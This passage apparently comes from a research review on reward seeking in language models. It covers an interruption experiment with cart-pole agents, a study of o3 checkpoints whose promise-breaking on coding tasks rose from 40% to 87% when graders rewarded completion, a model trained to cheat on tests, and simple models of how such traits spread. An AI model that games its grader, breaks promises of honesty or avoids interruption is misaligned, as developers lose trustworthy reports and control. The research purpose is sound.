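An informal experiment by Möhn comes closer to a direct comparison. Sarsa and Q-learning agents balanced a pole on a cart, and an interruption ended the episode whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Cart positions are continuous, so no learner can store each one separately. Interruptions shifted the average position left, from −0.06 to −0.12 for Sarsa and from −0.07 to −0.16 for Q-learning. This is compatible with the worry that off-policy learning offers no protection here. However, the interruptions did not follow the theorem's schedule, earlier runs had varied widely, and Möhn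 drew hardly any conclusions.

### How reward seeking spreads

Current training raises a related concern, that a model may learn to pursue whatever earns reward from the automated grader that scores its answers. Such a model behaves identically to one that does what its developers intend whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on synthetic documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. A second copy got the same documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy moves towards what its documents say the grader prefers, the model's behavior follows the grader's preference. As a check, they trained models to please a known authority, and the method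 correctly identified that authority.

They applied this to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion (%) | Promises broken if it rewards honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
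|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

Across 14 coding evaluations, the model also tended to side with the grader over users or developers more as the run progressed, while its choices in comparisons that did not involve the grader changed little. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

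These results cover coding tasks and one main training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning evidently does not always produce reward seeking at a level this method detects.

A trait can become more common even in a table. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulated a tabular policy in which a trait had no effect on the reward but was correlated with the quality that did. The trait spread when the correlation was positive and declined when it was negative. For a single prompt and a small update that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta r}$, the change in the trait's frequency is about

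$$\eta\;\mathrm{Cov}(\text{trait},\,r).$$

If half the responses have the trait and their average reward is 0.6, compared with 0.4 for the rest, the covariance is 0.05. A step with $\eta=0.1$ then raises the trait's frequency from 50% to about 50.5%.

In a tabular policy, training reinforces behavior separately for each prompt, so a habit of working out what the grader wants can become common on coding prompts without affecting medical ones. With shared parameters, the habit can spread to prompts that were never in the training data, much as emergent misalignment spreads from one domain to others.

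Shared parameters also change which habits become strongest. Suppose a habit that suits only one environment gains 1 unit per training step there, while a general habit gains 0.2 units per step in any environment. After 1,000 steps in a single environment, the specific habit has gained 1,000 units and the general habit 200. If the developer divides the same 1,000 steps equally among ten environments, each specific habit gains only 100 units, but a general habit with shared parameters still gains 200. In a table with separate entries for each environment, the general habit would gain only 20 units in each and remain weaker than the specific habit there.

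Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. *Physics of RL* proposes the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward seeking more likely, and supports it with a toy model. In the model, reward seeking can come to dominate however rare it is at the start, if the training is varied enough, and the variety required follows roughly a power law. The o3 experiments compared checkpoints from one run and did not vary the mix of environments, so they don't test this hypothesis.

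Developers often address poor generalization by adding new kinds of training tasks to stop a model from relying on a narrow shortcut. If the hypothesis is right, this could strengthen reward seeking. A new task penalizes reward seeking only when the grader's judgment differs from the model's prediction. On all other tasks, a model that correctly predicts the grader's judgment scores as well as one that shares the developers' aims, and each success reinforces reward seeking across tasks.
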